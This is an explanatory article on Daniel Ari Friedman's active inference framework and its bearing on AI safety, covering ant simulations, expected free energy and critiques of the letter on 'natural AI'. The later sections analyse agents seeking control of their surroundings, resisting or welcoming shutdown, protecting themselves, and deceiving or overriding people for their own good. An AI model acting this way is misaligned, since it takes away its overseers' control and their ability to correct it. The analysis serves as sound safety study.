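# Daniel Ari Friedman on active inference and AI safety

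## Who Friedman is and what he means by an agent

Daniel Ari Friedman is a biologist who studies ant colonies and a co-founder of the Active Inference Institute, an educational non-profit. Active inference models agents as using both perception and action to reduce one quantity, free energy, under a model of the world. It builds on the free energy principle, the claim that any system that persists can be described as keeping its sensory surprise low. Both ideas come from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Friedman teaches them, applies them to ants, teams and organisations, and argues that they are a better basis for understanding agents than reward alone.

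Friedman came to active inference from fieldwork on ants. His *Resume* (Friedman, 2024) lists a Stanford doctorate under the ant ecologist Deborah Gordon from 2014 to 2019 and a postdoctoral fellowship at UC Davis until 2023. For the doctorate, he counted foraging harvester ants in Arizona and measured dopamine and gene activity in their brains to learn why colonies behave differently from one another. In No Way Out's *Active Inference = Real OODA*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2023, Friedman recalled finishing a paper on active inference in remote teams in September 2020 and concluding that the theory's applications lagged far behind its promises. He and his colleagues founded a lab to close that gap, which later became the Active Inference Institute. KuppingerCole's *Daniel Friedman*, a speaker biography from 2024, gives his title as President. The institute's *January 2026 Newsletter*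 lists him as one of ten directors, and its *April 2026 Newsletter* is signed by its officers, "Alexandra & Daniel".

Friedman has set out his views in interviews, preprints, an open letter and a comment to a US government agency. Very little of this is about AI safety. His résumé lists about seventy papers, preprints and public comments, and only two titles concern public policy on AI: the letter and the agency comment, both from 2023 and written with others. An account of his views on safe AI therefore has to start from what he says about agents in general.

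### From a thermometer to free energy

Friedman likes to begin with the example of a thermometer. Someone expects a reading of 40 degrees and gets 45. To treat this as inference, the observer needs a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce what the observer sees. The model also includes what the observer expects or prefers to see. The true temperature of the room is a hidden state, which nobody can observe directly. The observer sees only the reading, which depends on the true temperature.

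The theory also uses a Markov blanket to distinguish the agent from everything else. In a network of variables, a blanket is a set that makes two other sets conditionally independent, so anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by learning the state of the inside. Friedman's simplest example is the present, which is a blanket between the past and the future if the past can affect the future only through it. For an agent, as he told the philosopher Andrea Hiott in *From Ants to Active Inference with Daniel Ari Friedman*, the blanket has two kinds of states. The modeller labels the inbound dependencies perception and the outbound ones action, and calls whatever happens inside cognition. The environment is the fourth part. He objects when people say that a blanket separates an agent from its world, because it equally connects them. He also told Hiott that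 every node in such a network has a blanket around it, and that the modeller chooses which node to label "internal".

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation. Unlike the mismatch of 5 degrees, it is measured in units of information, which are called nats when the logarithm is natural. Friedman gives three readings, 40, 45 and 100, but no spread, so this example assumes a bell curve around 40 with a standard deviation of 5. A reading *o* then carries (*o* − 40)² / 50 more nats of surprise than the expected reading does. This excess is 0.5 nats at 45 and 72 nats at 100, so a mismatch 12 times as large produces 144 times as much excess surprise.

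Why not simply minimise surprise, then? Because in most models nobody can calculate it. The probability of an observation is a sum over every combination of hidden causes that could have produced it, and thirty yes-or-no causes already make over a billion combinations. Variational free energy avoids the sum. The agent adopts a provisional belief *q* about the hidden state *s*, and the free energy is the average, under *q*, of

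ln *q*(*s*) − ln *p*(*o*, *s*),

which requires only the joint probability that the generative model supplies directly. Algebra shows that this equals the surprise plus a second term, the divergence between *q* and the correct belief given the observation. The divergence is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise, and it touches surprise exactly when the belief is correct.

In the thermometer example, suppose the true temperature varies around 40 degrees with a standard deviation of 4, and the instrument's error has a standard deviation of 3. Together they give the spread of 5 used above. If the reading is 45 and the observer keeps the old belief, the free energy is about 1.27 nats above the surprise. If the observer moves the belief to 43.2 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2.4, the free energy equals the surprise. The surprise has not changed, because the reading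 is still 45. The observer can lower it only by acting, for instance by turning down the heating.

Friedman prefers free energy because an agent can improve it a little at a time as data arrive, whereas calculating surprise would require one huge computation. He points out that statisticians have used the same bound for decades and that it is also used to train variational autoencoders, a common type of neural network. Active inference uses the bound to choose actions as well as to revise beliefs.

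### Agents with and without plans

When the podcast's host suggested that an agent is something that can plan, Friedman added what he called a "half caveat". He counts a metronome as a very simple active agent, though it acts on its surroundings without comparing possible actions. Other agents do compare possible futures, and the theory describes them with a richer generative model that includes the consequences of actions not yet taken. His example is a chess computer, which could in principle play out every legal continuation but has to prune because there are too many. In active inference, a policy is a possible course of action that an agent evaluates before acting. The agent scores each policy by its expected free energy, which combines the satisfaction of preferences with the reduction of uncertainty.

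So agency for Friedman is a matter of degree, and even very simple systems can have some. He insists that describing something as an agent is a map that an observer draws, which keeps the idea from being absurd. He said on the podcast that one can model a tiger's planning as the comparison of expected free energies today, without waiting for systems that run active inference "from their heart on out". The same goes for a team, or for a program whose designers never heard of the theory. When Hiott pressed him on whether an ant really infers anything, he replied that inference is what the algorithm does when someone runs it on a computer, and that it is probably wrong to say that any living system performs active inference the way the program does.

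The claim that a program is an active inference agent can therefore have two meanings that are easy to confuse. It may mean that engineers wrote the algorithm into the program, which one can check in the code, or that someone has modelled the program that way. Such a model is informative about the program only to the extent that it predicts what the program does.

### A colony of simulated ants

Friedman used his old subject, insects, as a test case for active inference. In *Active Inferants*, Friedman, Tschantz and colleagues (2021) built what they call the first active inference model of insect behaviour and the first of stigmergy, the coordination of animals through traces they leave in the environment. Friedman and Axel Constant wrote the first draft, Constant and Alec Tschantz designed the simulation, and Maxwell Ramstead and Friston made substantial additions.

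The simulated colony forages in a T-shaped maze on a grid of 40 by 40 cells, with the nest at the foot of the T and food in one of the arms. Every 500 steps the food switches arms, three times in a run of 2,000 steps. The colonies have 10, 30, 50 or 70 ants. An ant can sense the pheromone in its own cell and the eight around it, on a scale from 1 to 10, and has no picture of the maze beyond that. Four components make up its decision model:

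- A, the probability of each pheromone level at each of the nine cells;
- B, where each of the nine possible moves (including staying put) leads;
- C, a preference for denser pheromone;
- D, the belief about where the ant starts.

At every step the ant updates its beliefs, scores the nine moves by expected free energy and draws one at random, with better-scoring moves more likely. It leaves no trail on the way out. Once it finds food, it heads home, guided by pheromone and the direction of the nest, and lays a trail that slowly decays.

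Colonies of all four sizes found the food and recruited nestmates to it. When the ants preferred dense pheromone, the colony's trail settled on one arm of the maze, then gradually switched to the other after the food moved. This switching did not appear when the ants had no preference among pheromone levels. The number of round trips per ant varied with colony size, but Friedman and colleagues do not generalise from that because they plotted only one representative run for each size and did not vary the maze size or the rate at which ants lay pheromone. They describe their measure of swarm cohesion as an average distance between ants and report about 100 for the smallest colony and 900 for the largest, but no two cells on the grid are more than about 55 apart. The figures look like sums over nestmates. Dividing them by colony size gives roughly 10 and 13 cells, a much smaller difference.

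The ants here pursue pheromone, and food only switches them from outbound to homebound. In the usual account of foraging, food is the reward and the trail is a cue that leads to it. These ants have no preference for food and don't know where the food is. The trails on the ground hold the map of the maze, and the colony solves a problem that no single ant represents. This result is useful for thinking about groups of agents because inspecting one member's preferences would not reveal what the group achieves.

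This is a smaller result about agency than it may sound, though. The paper states that the decision model belongs to the single ant, so the simulation does not treat the colony as an agent with beliefs of its own. Much of the behaviour also depends on two rules that the modellers wrote in by hand: ants lay pheromone only on the way home from food, and they know roughly which way home is. Inference plays little part. The ant senses accurately and its moves always succeed, so it has nothing to find out, and the score of a move depends only on how much the ant prefers the pheromone level there. That makes its behaviour a random walk biased towards stronger scent, which is how the paper itself introduces the task. The paper claims that the active inference version has the advantage that other researchers can extend it and connect it to models of the same type. *Collective behavior from surprise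 minimization*, a later paper on animals that move in groups, which Friston co-wrote without Friedman, makes a better case for the approach. Its simulated individuals minimise surprise, and from this alone the model recovers the "social forces" that older models of flocks and schools assumed. It also gives a probabilistic meaning to weights that modellers used to pick ad hoc.

### The objection from generality

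Friedman said on the podcast that active inference can describe anything with persistence, including a rock. If the theory fits a rock as well as a mind, it is hard to see what we would learn from finding that something fits it.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, argues in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* that the principle is a tautology. It is true of anything that maintains itself and keeps its body intact, so whatever follows from it can be derived directly from those premises. Byrnes acknowledges that this alone doesn't make the principle useless. Noether's theorem, which ties every symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity, is a tautology in the same sense, but physicists would be foolish to avoid it because they would keep running into it in ordinary problems. Byrnes says he never runs into the free energy principle this way, and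 he has yet to see a concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that wasn't easier to state without it.

Byrnes's best illustration is a thermostat. On the active inference reading, the thermostat "predicts" a constant room temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true. If the mechanism sticks a little, or if the heater starts only when two thermostats both signal for heat, people who think of the device as a feedback loop can quickly work out what will happen. Byrnes bets that people who think of it as a predictor cannot, and that even the theory's specialists would quietly fall back on the feedback loop. He adds that the word "prediction" loses its meaning if it covers both a thermostat and a supercomputer that forecasts the weather. The supercomputer produces a signal now that approximates a later one, which the thermostat does not do. The distinction matters for AI because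 it is important to know whether a system has an explicit model of the future that it can use to plan. In comments under the post, Byrnes asked for a definition of "agent" on which he counts as one and a rock or a flame does not.

*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* goes further and calls the free energy principle "fundamentally unscientific" because it evades falsification. This seems the weaker criticism. In *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Beren Millidge invents a "Principle of Prime Action", according to which particles move so as to make a certain physical quantity a prime number. It is unfalsifiable because, with enough ingenuity, it can be reconciled with any motion. The real principle of least action is still far better because it yields simple descriptions. By that standard, the free energy principle should be judged by whether it leads people to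 simple models that work, which is close to Byrnes's test.

Roman Leventov answered Byrnes point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He regards generality as the purpose of the framework, because nobody knows what architecture the first artificial general intelligence will have, and alignment researchers need terms for goals and agency that do not presuppose one. He thinks control theory suits engineered devices such as thermostats but is a very incomplete guide to brains and large neural networks, which grow or learn. As an example of where active inference is useful, he offered DishBrain, an experiment in which cultured neurons appeared to learn the video game Pong. A commenter on the reply objected that the cultures returned the ball about once per rally, little better than luck with a wide paddle. Leventov admitted that he had only skimmed the DishBrain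 paper beyond its abstract.

Leventov concedes that the free energy principle by itself does not seem to be a theory of agency, because it concerns a system's beliefs about the present. Active inference adds beliefs about the future, which serve as goals, and he finds it most coherent to treat that addition as inspired by the principle, not derived from it. He also doubts that active inference can be the final theory of agency, since real minds may hold beliefs that no single consistent probability model can combine. Separating active inference from the principle answers Byrnes's tautology charge for active inference, because a specific claim about how a system chooses its actions can be false. But it also means that the principle's mathematical standing does not carry over to such claims, so each one needs its own evidence.

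Friedman told Hiott that active inference implies nothing about any particular system, just as a pen doesn't determine which words someone will write with it. He compares it to linear regression, which no one expects to be true or false of a disease until someone fits it to patient data. He also brought up a fence post. One can say that the post performs perfect inference about where it should be, but it can't act, and simply saying that the post is there leaves nothing out. In such a case, he said, the word "cognition" adds nothing. On the podcast he acknowledged that the theory's generality frustrates people, and called it an opportunity to take the framework "the last mile" to systems that people care about.

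That answer accepts most of the objection. Friedman's framework does not rule out a rock, so it cannot supply the definition Byrnes asked for. A particular generative model can rule things out if someone writes it down and compares its predictions with behaviour and with a simpler rival. *Active Inferants* made neither comparison for real ants. Ramstead, who co-wrote it, has also argued with Sakthivadivel and Friston, in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022), that using the free energy principle properly does not involve confusing map with territory. He announced a lecture on the principle for September 2026. In his abstract, on the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* page, he promises to cover both its uses and the ways in which it "has yet to live up to the hype".

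## Preferences, uncertainty and the comparison with reward

Active inference's most specific claim about agents is that they score policies by expected free energy. On No Way Out, Friedman said this score has two parts. Epistemic value is how much the agent will learn by taking a path, and pragmatic value is how well the path will satisfy its preferences. When there is nothing left to learn, Friedman said, the score becomes "a utility seeking equation". When no preferences are at stake, the agent seeks only information and novelty. Otherwise the two values share a "common currency", so a company can weigh exploratory research against fine-tuning what it already does.

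He illustrated active sensing with a finger resting on a desk. A person can't tell whether the surface is rough or smooth without moving the finger. The movement satisfies no preference by itself and is useful only for the information it provides.

### Two levers

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the most common formula for the score. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe the state of the world directly.) With *C* for the agent's preferences, it reads

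*G* = −E[ln *p*(*o*|*C*)] − E[KL(*q*(*s*|*o*) ‖ *q*(*s*))].

- *G* is the expected free energy of one policy, and lower is better.
- *o* is a possible observation, and E is the average over the observations that the agent predicts if it follows the policy.
- *p*(*o*|*C*) is the probability that the preferences assign to an observation, which is high for what the agent prefers.
- *s* is the hidden state, *q*(*s*) is the agent's belief about it before the observation, and *q*(*s*|*o*) is its belief afterwards.
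- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief moves and is zero if it stays put.

The first average is the pragmatic value and the second is the epistemic value. Both carry a minus sign because the agent minimises *G*.

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. Lever A pays half the time. Lever B pays 90% of the time if the machine is in state 1 and 10% of the time if it is in state 2, and the two states are equally likely. The agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.8 to payment and 0.2 to no payment. Each lever has an even chance of paying, so the pragmatic part of the score is −(0.5 ln 0.8 + 0.5 ln 0.2) = 0.916 nats for both. Lever A reveals nothing about the state, so its score is 0.916. Lever B moves the agent's belief from 50–50 to either 90–10 or 10–90, a divergence of 0.368 nats. Subtracting this gives lever B a score of 0.548, and the agent pulls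 it because its score is lower.

Once the agent knows that the machine is in state 1, it can learn nothing more from lever B, but the lever now pays 90% of the time and scores 0.362. If the 0.8 and 0.2 were swapped, so that the agent preferred no payment, lever B would score 1.471 and the agent would pull A.

| What the agent knows and prefers | Lever A | Lever B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State unknown, prefers payment | 0.916 | 0.548 | B |
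| State 1 known, prefers payment | 0.916 | 0.362 | B |
| State 1 known, prefers no payment | 0.916 | 1.471 | A |

Information and payment are both measured in nats, and the preferences determine how much payment a given amount of information is worth. Going from no payment to payment is worth ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or 1.386 nats, so the 0.368 nats of information are worth as much as an extra 27 percentage points of payment. While the state is unknown, the agent would pull B even if A paid 76% of the time. With preferences of 0.99 and 0.01, it would switch to A if A paid more than 58% of the time.

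### Is a preference a reward by another name?

Friedman drew only a brief contrast with reinforcement learning on the podcast. While recommending a dissertation on "free energy governance", he said he looked forward to rethinking management "within the context not of reward and reinforcement learning" but of modern cognitive science and cognitive security (protecting how people, groups and machines make sense of the world and make decisions). He did not argue for this view on the podcast, and the detailed comparisons are by other people.

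In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward and the agent maximises the total it expects to receive. In active inference, the designer instead writes preferences into the generative model. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) states that preferred outcomes "are prior beliefs". Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, call this an "optimism bias". The model assigns higher probability to the sensations the agent prefers, which makes the courses of action that produce them more plausible.

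In the pragmatic term, preferences are equivalent to rewards. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, turn any reward *R* into preferences by making the probability of each state proportional to exp(*βR*), where *β* sets how strongly the agent is motivated. They add that one can equally read log priors as rewards. Applying this formula with a reward of 1 for payment, 0 for no payment and a *β* of 1.386 gives the lever agent's preferences. Friston is a co-author, so this reading comes from proponents of active inference.

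The information term is harder to translate into a reward. Ordinary expected reward is linear in the agent's beliefs. For example, if a state is worth 1 and the agent believes it has a 50% chance of being in it, the expected reward is 0.5. Wei shows that the information term is not linear in beliefs, because the agent learns most from an observation when it is unsure. A reward that depends only on the state of the world can't reproduce this. The reward would have to depend on the agent's beliefs, as it does in some reinforcement learning methods that add a bonus for information.

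Another argument for active inference, made in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), is that a standard reinforcement learning agent has no principled way to resolve its uncertainty about whether its reward function is correct, because the reward lies outside its inference. That is a real weakness, but moving the goal into the model doesn't fix it. The lever agent is unsure about the machine but never about the 0.8 in its preferences. To make it unsure about those, a designer would have to give it several candidate preferences and some evidence that bears on which is right. Da Costa and colleagues describe active inference agents that learn about rewards by treating the reward signal as one more observation and counting which states produce it. Such an agent learns where the reward is, but not whether it should pursue it. They also note that a Bayesian reinforcement learner could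 hold a prior over its reward function, so either kind of agent can be designed to be uncertain about its goals.

### Where the information term comes from

Advocates of active inference often say that curiosity follows from minimising free energy, whereas reinforcement learning has to add it separately. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) examined this claim in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* and disagreed. All three work within the theory, and Tschantz contributed to the ant simulation.

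They asked what variational free energy becomes when applied to the future. It should still measure the gap between the agent's belief after an observation and its model, and still be an upper bound on surprise. The quantity with both properties, which they call the free energy of the future, penalizes information gain. Expected free energy equals this quantity minus the information gain. They conclude that the information term is "present by construction" and does not come from variational inference.

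They also say that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration, but the effect seems milder in the lever example. By their own identity, the free energy of the future is 0.548 + 0.368 = 0.916 for lever B, the same as for lever A, because B's better fit to the model offsets the penalty for learning. The agent would be indifferent between the levers, and B's whole advantage comes from the subtraction.

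Millidge and colleagues propose instead to minimise the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires. This objective keeps the same information term and needs two models, an accurate one for prediction and a biased one for goals. They point out that this removes the standard account's puzzle of how an agent could predict accurately if its only model were biased towards what it prefers.

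Two papers from 2026 try to recover the original claim. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* adds "epistemic priors" to the generative model and proves that ordinary variational free energy then splits into expected free energy and a penalty for changing beliefs. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* extends the method to agents that also learn the parameters of their model, and describes the approach as "keep the objective and change the model". This does unify perception and planning under one objective. But the modeller chooses the epistemic priors to produce the information term, so curiosity is still built in by hand, through the model instead of the objective. These priors also depend on the agent's current beliefs, which is unusual for a prior, and the method in the second paper needs a further correction for planning.

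That doesn't make it a bad idea. It does mean that one has to defend it by what it achieves, like any exploration bonus.

### When the two agree

A reward maximiser that plans ahead under uncertainty also seeks information. With two pulls of the levers and a reward of 1 per payment, its expected total is 1.0 if it starts with A. If it starts with B, the first pull has an expected reward of 0.5. After a payment, the probability of state 1 is 90%, so it pulls B again, with an 82% chance of payment. After no payment, it switches to A, which pays 50% of the time. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.16, so it starts with B. It does this without a curiosity term, because the information from the first pull raises the expected reward from the second.

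Wei, who works at the research lab of VERSES, a company that develops active inference, uses this fact to explain what expected free energy does. In the standard scheme, the agent plans as if it will not revise its beliefs along the way. If it counted only reward, it would score the levers equally, because every fixed sequence of two pulls yields an average reward of 1.0. Adding epistemic value leads it to choose B. Wei proves a bound on how much reward the agent loses and concludes that the information term is what lets expected free energy approximate the best possible reward-maximising behaviour.

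The approximation can fail in the other direction. With one pull left, information about the machine is useless to a reward maximiser. If lever A paid 75%, the maximiser would pull A, while the active inference agent in the example would still pull B, which pays 50%. Wei warns that such an agent may be "distracted" from its task by the chance to gain information.

Da Costa and colleagues worked out when active inference and reward maximization coincide exactly. They assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world, that its inferences are exact and that *β* goes to infinity, so that the agent prefers only the most rewarding states. Then the standard scheme is optimal when planning one step ahead, but not beyond, because it weighs every continuation of an action, including those the agent would abandon after seeing how the first step turned out. A recursive version called sophisticated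 inference assumes at each step that the agent will go on to choose well, and is optimal over any finite number of steps.

The agreement depends largely on the last condition. As *β* grows, a payment is worth more and more nats while the information in lever B stays at 0.368. In the limit, where the agreement is exact, curiosity only breaks ties, so the distinctive part of active inference hardly matters.

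### What the experiments compare

If the objectives are this close, the case for active inference has to rest partly on performance. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reviews the comparisons and finds that active inference agents often match classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks. Most of these agents need a learned model of the world, and often explicit planning, while some reinforcement learners need neither. *Active Inference with People* (2026) studies experiments that adapt to participants as they go. In its simulation, active inference was competitive with two established methods for allocating treatments, Thompson sampling and exploration sampling, and occasionally beat them. Its performance depended on how strongly the experimenters set the preferences, as the trade-off between preferences and uncertainty would suggest. The simulation used a single set of underlying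 rewards, and the paper warns against generalising from it.

AXIOM, a 2025 system from Conor Heins, Friston and others, mastered arcade games within 10,000 steps of interaction. In an updated version of their 2024 paper, *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues call its efficiency remarkable compared with deep reinforcement learning. But AXIOM also models the screen as a set of objects. The same paper says that "theory-based" reinforcement learning, whose agents hold beliefs about the causal structure of a game, learns as efficiently as people do. This suggests that much of the gain may come from having a structured model, whichever objective the agent uses.

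Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026), in *JAXbounce*, built a harder test because earlier active inference agents had played Pong-like games on grids as small as 5 by 6 cells. In their game a ball falls towards a bat, and the agent must infer the ball's position, and in the harder versions its speed, from noisy readings or images. They ran over 10,000 simulations across three levels of difficulty and eight noise conditions, with 30 trials for each agent in each experiment. The agents compared 100 to 400 candidate plans, looking up to 100 time steps ahead, or about 1.7 seconds. Kaul and colleagues report that the agents kept pursuing their preferences as uncertainty increased. But they compared the agents with a hand-written controller that calculates where the ball will land, not with a reinforcement learner, and most runs left out the information term. The experiment therefore tests planning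 under noise more than it compares active inference with maximising reward.

### Who sets the preferences

Friedman told No Way Out that the theory "by itself is not a normative principle" about what anyone should do. One could use it to describe a failing business, a car driving off a cliff or a fighter pilot falling out of the sky. He also said that behaviour is optimal given the generative model, but that this doesn't mean a startup will succeed or that other people will accept what someone does.

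*Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* opens by calling active inference "a normative principle". The theory is normative in the sense that it specifies the best action for a given set of preferences. It does not specify which preferences to have, and Friedman is right that this is the part that matters when people ask what they should do. The third row of the lever table is an example, since the agent that avoids payment calculates just as well as the one that seeks it.

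For an artificial agent, someone has to choose *C*. Friedman gives the example of an organisation that expects its bank balance and product usage to grow at certain rates, so that growth counts as low surprise. Such a model does not specify how the money comes in unless someone writes that down too.

Da Costa and colleagues argue in their paper on aligned agents that the score still encourages caution, because the agent steers away from outcomes to which its preferences assign little probability. The effect can be strong, since an outcome with a preferred probability of one in a million carries a penalty of 13.8 nats, far more than anything at stake in the lever example. But it applies only to harms that the preferences treat as improbable. Da Costa and colleagues also expect such an agent to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. The information term makes asking valuable,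 but that value falls to zero once the agent is certain, even if the agent is wrong.

### Learning preferences from people

In the same paper, Da Costa and colleagues propose that the agent should learn its preferences from people. In active inference, an agent's world model contains its preferences, so an artificial agent that inferred a person's model would learn what the person prefers and could act to bring it about. They define a person's well-being as the log probability that the person's model assigns to what they experience, and harm as the negative of that quantity. They sketch a version of Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. In their version, the agent's preferences assign high probability to low harm, and the agent tries to reduce its uncertainty about how the person is doing.

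One objection to the definition is that it can count good news as more harmful than bad news. Someone who is 90% sure of bad news suffers 0.105 nats of "harm" if it comes, but 2.303 if the news is good. Da Costa and colleagues could reply that the model describes how things should go from the person's point of view, not how the person forecasts them. A designer can stipulate that an artificial agent's expectations are its preferences. In people the two can differ, and an observer has to distinguish them by watching what people do.

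The lever example shows how hard that can be. Someone who prefers payment and someone who prefers no payment would both pull B first, since the pragmatic part is 0.916 for either lever and only B is informative. An observer therefore learns nothing from the first pull about what either person wants. If B pays, the first person pulls it again and the second switches to A. The observer can learn something from this second pull, but only by also knowing what each person believed at the time.

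Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Agents that can represent people with quite different models from their own have yet to be developed. Understanding someone also does not guarantee goodwill, since an adversary could use the same knowledge to manipulate them. Even a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good, or override explicit orders if it inferred that disobedience would leave them better off. They therefore suggest limiting what such agents can do until the agents understand people well enough. When several people are involved, the designer needs a joint preference over everyone's well-being, which they call a complex ethical and societal question outside the paper's scope. People would still have to decide whose preferences count and how much.

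### Control of the surroundings

Instrumental convergence is a separate worry that arises with almost any preferences. It is the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining control of their surroundings. The argument applies easily to active inference, because an agent lowers its expected free energy by bringing about the observations it prefers, and it can do so more reliably in an environment it controls. The theory sets no limit on how far ahead the agent looks, and a longer horizon gives it more time to benefit from control.

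Suppose the lever machine has a switch that sets its state. The agent that prefers payment sets it to state 1 and pulls B, for a score of 0.362, where lower is better. The agent that prefers no payment sets it to state 2 and gets the same score. If someone only told them the state, each would average 0.639, so both do better by taking the switch, even though their preferences are opposite.

The formal work offers some support for this. Da Costa and colleagues proved that when several plans earn the maximum reward, an active inference agent picks the one that leaves its future states most varied, which they describe as keeping options open. This is weak evidence of a drive for control, because the rule only breaks ties and an agent's future states can be varied without the agent controlling them. The sketch of Asimov's laws is stronger evidence. In it, the designer specifies only the preference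 for preventing harm, but Da Costa and colleagues expect that the robot might also learn to protect itself, because it must exist to prevent harm. They welcome this as a recovery of Asimov's Third Law, which ranks self-protection below human safety and obedience to orders. It is also a standard example of instrumental convergence, and whether the robot would keep to that ranking depends on how well it has understood what harms people.

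A reward maximiser would want the switch too, so replacing reward with preferences does not remove the incentive. The direction of the incentive depends on what the agent prefers. If a person can shut the machine down and the agent registers this as no payment, shutdown scores 1.609 for the agent that prefers payment, which is worse than either lever. For the agent that prefers no payment, it scores 0.223, which is better than either. A designer could therefore write a tolerance for shutdown into the preferences, but would have to weight it correctly against everything else the agent prefers, as a designer of rewards would.

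## Language models and the 2023 letter on natural AI

Most AI systems that people use today are built on language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict the next piece of text and then to act as assistants. In December 2023, Friedman, Friston, the biologist Michael Levin and 21 others signed an open letter, *A Natural AI Based on The Science of Computational Physics*, which criticised these models and predicted that AI based on the science of living systems would soon overtake them.

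The letter is written collectively ("We the undersigned"), and no sentence is credited to Friedman. The publication record (Clippinger, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) lists all 24 signatories as creators, with Friedman sixth. Boston Global Forum's version (2023) has 26 names, including his. His connection to the letter goes beyond his signature, since the letter gives a contact address at the Active Inference Institute and names the institute as one of three organisations that would carry the work forward. Still, the letter shows only that he endorsed the text as a whole.

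The signatories grant that language models exceeded the expectations of their most enthusiastic supporters. They credit engineering ingenuity and say that nobody used scientific principles or independent performance standards to guide the research or judge the results. As a result, they say, current models are "corpus bound", and the criteria that set their parameters are inside an "undecipherable" black box. The signatories call prevailing ideas of superintelligence "ill founded" and trace the talk of existential threat to apocalyptic science fiction, though they think the potential for abuse and negligent use is enormous. They predict that "in the very near future" biologically grounded systems will be able to run on mobile devices, use far less energy, correct their own actions and goals, and vastly outperform "current and future centralized AI system architectures".

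### Bound to the corpus?

The letter does not define "corpus bound". If the term means only that a model learned from a body of text, it was true in 2023 but not much of a criticism. The criticism matters if the term means that a model cannot cope with anything its text didn't cover.

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of that. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and build a model of how the game behaves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the language model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning between moves. With that software and the highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It recorded the rules of each game in its own shorthand. When the testers also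 let it run code, it wrote a program for one game that compared its predictions with what it observed. ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, and it does not consider the result proof of artificial general intelligence.

A second test comes from mathematics. *OpenAI Unleashed 10,000 AI Agents on a 90-Year-Old Maths Problem* (Puri, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. *AI agents solve Navier-Stokes with a checkable proof* (Linford, 2026) reports that the proof passed the proof checker Lean. Because the problem was still open, no training text contained the answer, so on the stronger reading the best models of 2026 are not corpus bound.

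The charge that language models are black boxes is better supported. ARC Prize's testers could read Astra's notes but could not see the reasoning state that OpenAI's software preserved, and Astra got the higher score with that state preserved. "Undecipherable" is still too strong. In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025), Bo Wen, an IBM researcher who favours active inference, grants that people who study the inner workings of these networks have made progress, but adds that the work takes a great deal of computing and may not scale.

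### A weak loop from action to perception

A month before the letter, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) applied active inference to language models in *Predictive Minds* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. (Leventov is the researcher who answered Byrnes.) They argue that because text reflects the world, a system that gets good enough at predicting text should learn a model of the world behind it. They treat training as a language model's perception and its output as action, because the output affects the world when people publish it, carry out the plans in it or feed it to other software.

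What makes language models atypical, on this account, is that they hardly perceive the results of what they do. A hand moves and the eye sees it at once. A language model's output might affect its successor's training data a year later, if at all. Kulveit and colleagues expected three developments to tighten the loop:

- a model's published output ends up in the training data of the next one;
- developers fine-tune a model on its conversations with users;
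- a model learns continuously from users' responses.

They predicted that a tighter loop would make models more aware of themselves. Someone watching dozens of security cameras can quickly find themselves on the screens by waving a hand, and a model could locate itself the same way. They also predicted that models would begin to change the world to match their predictions, even if no developer tried to make them more like agents.

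In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked why a language model isn't already in a closed loop, since each word it writes becomes part of the input it responds to. Kulveit agreed that it "sort of is", but compared it to having a short-term memory that is never stored. A model forms most of its abstractions in pre-training, where there is no loop. He also suspected that causality is hard to learn well later if a system has first learned only by watching.

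Agents have since gone further than Filan's example. In ARC-AGI-3 the game responds to every move, so Astra perceives the effects of its actions on something other than its own text, which closes the loop at run time. The loop can also close during training, when the consequences of a model's actions shape what it learns. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) describes a model from the company Induction Labs that learned from experience it had found for itself and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out test of work in a computer terminal. Neither example includes the link that Kulveit and colleagues considered decisive, from what a model does after deployment to what it or its successor learns.

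The rise of agents does not confirm the letter's boldest prediction either. Developers have worked hard to make language models act as agents, so one would expect more agency with or without active inference. A proper test would be to take a model trained only to predict, feed the effects of its output back into its training, and look for signs that it had begun to steer what it would later have to predict.

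Kulveit's account also has difficulty explaining preferences. He told Filan that a model fresh from pre-training has no real equivalent of the fixed expectations, such as a normal body temperature, that drive an animal to act. Later training fixes some beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan objected that anyone can undo safety training for less than $100, which would be surprising if the training had given the model preferences fundamental to its behaviour. Kulveit replied that people have these expectations from the start and keep them in the background through a lifetime of learning. If he is right, it matters when a system acquires a preference, as well as how well someone has specified it.

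### A language model inside an active inference agent

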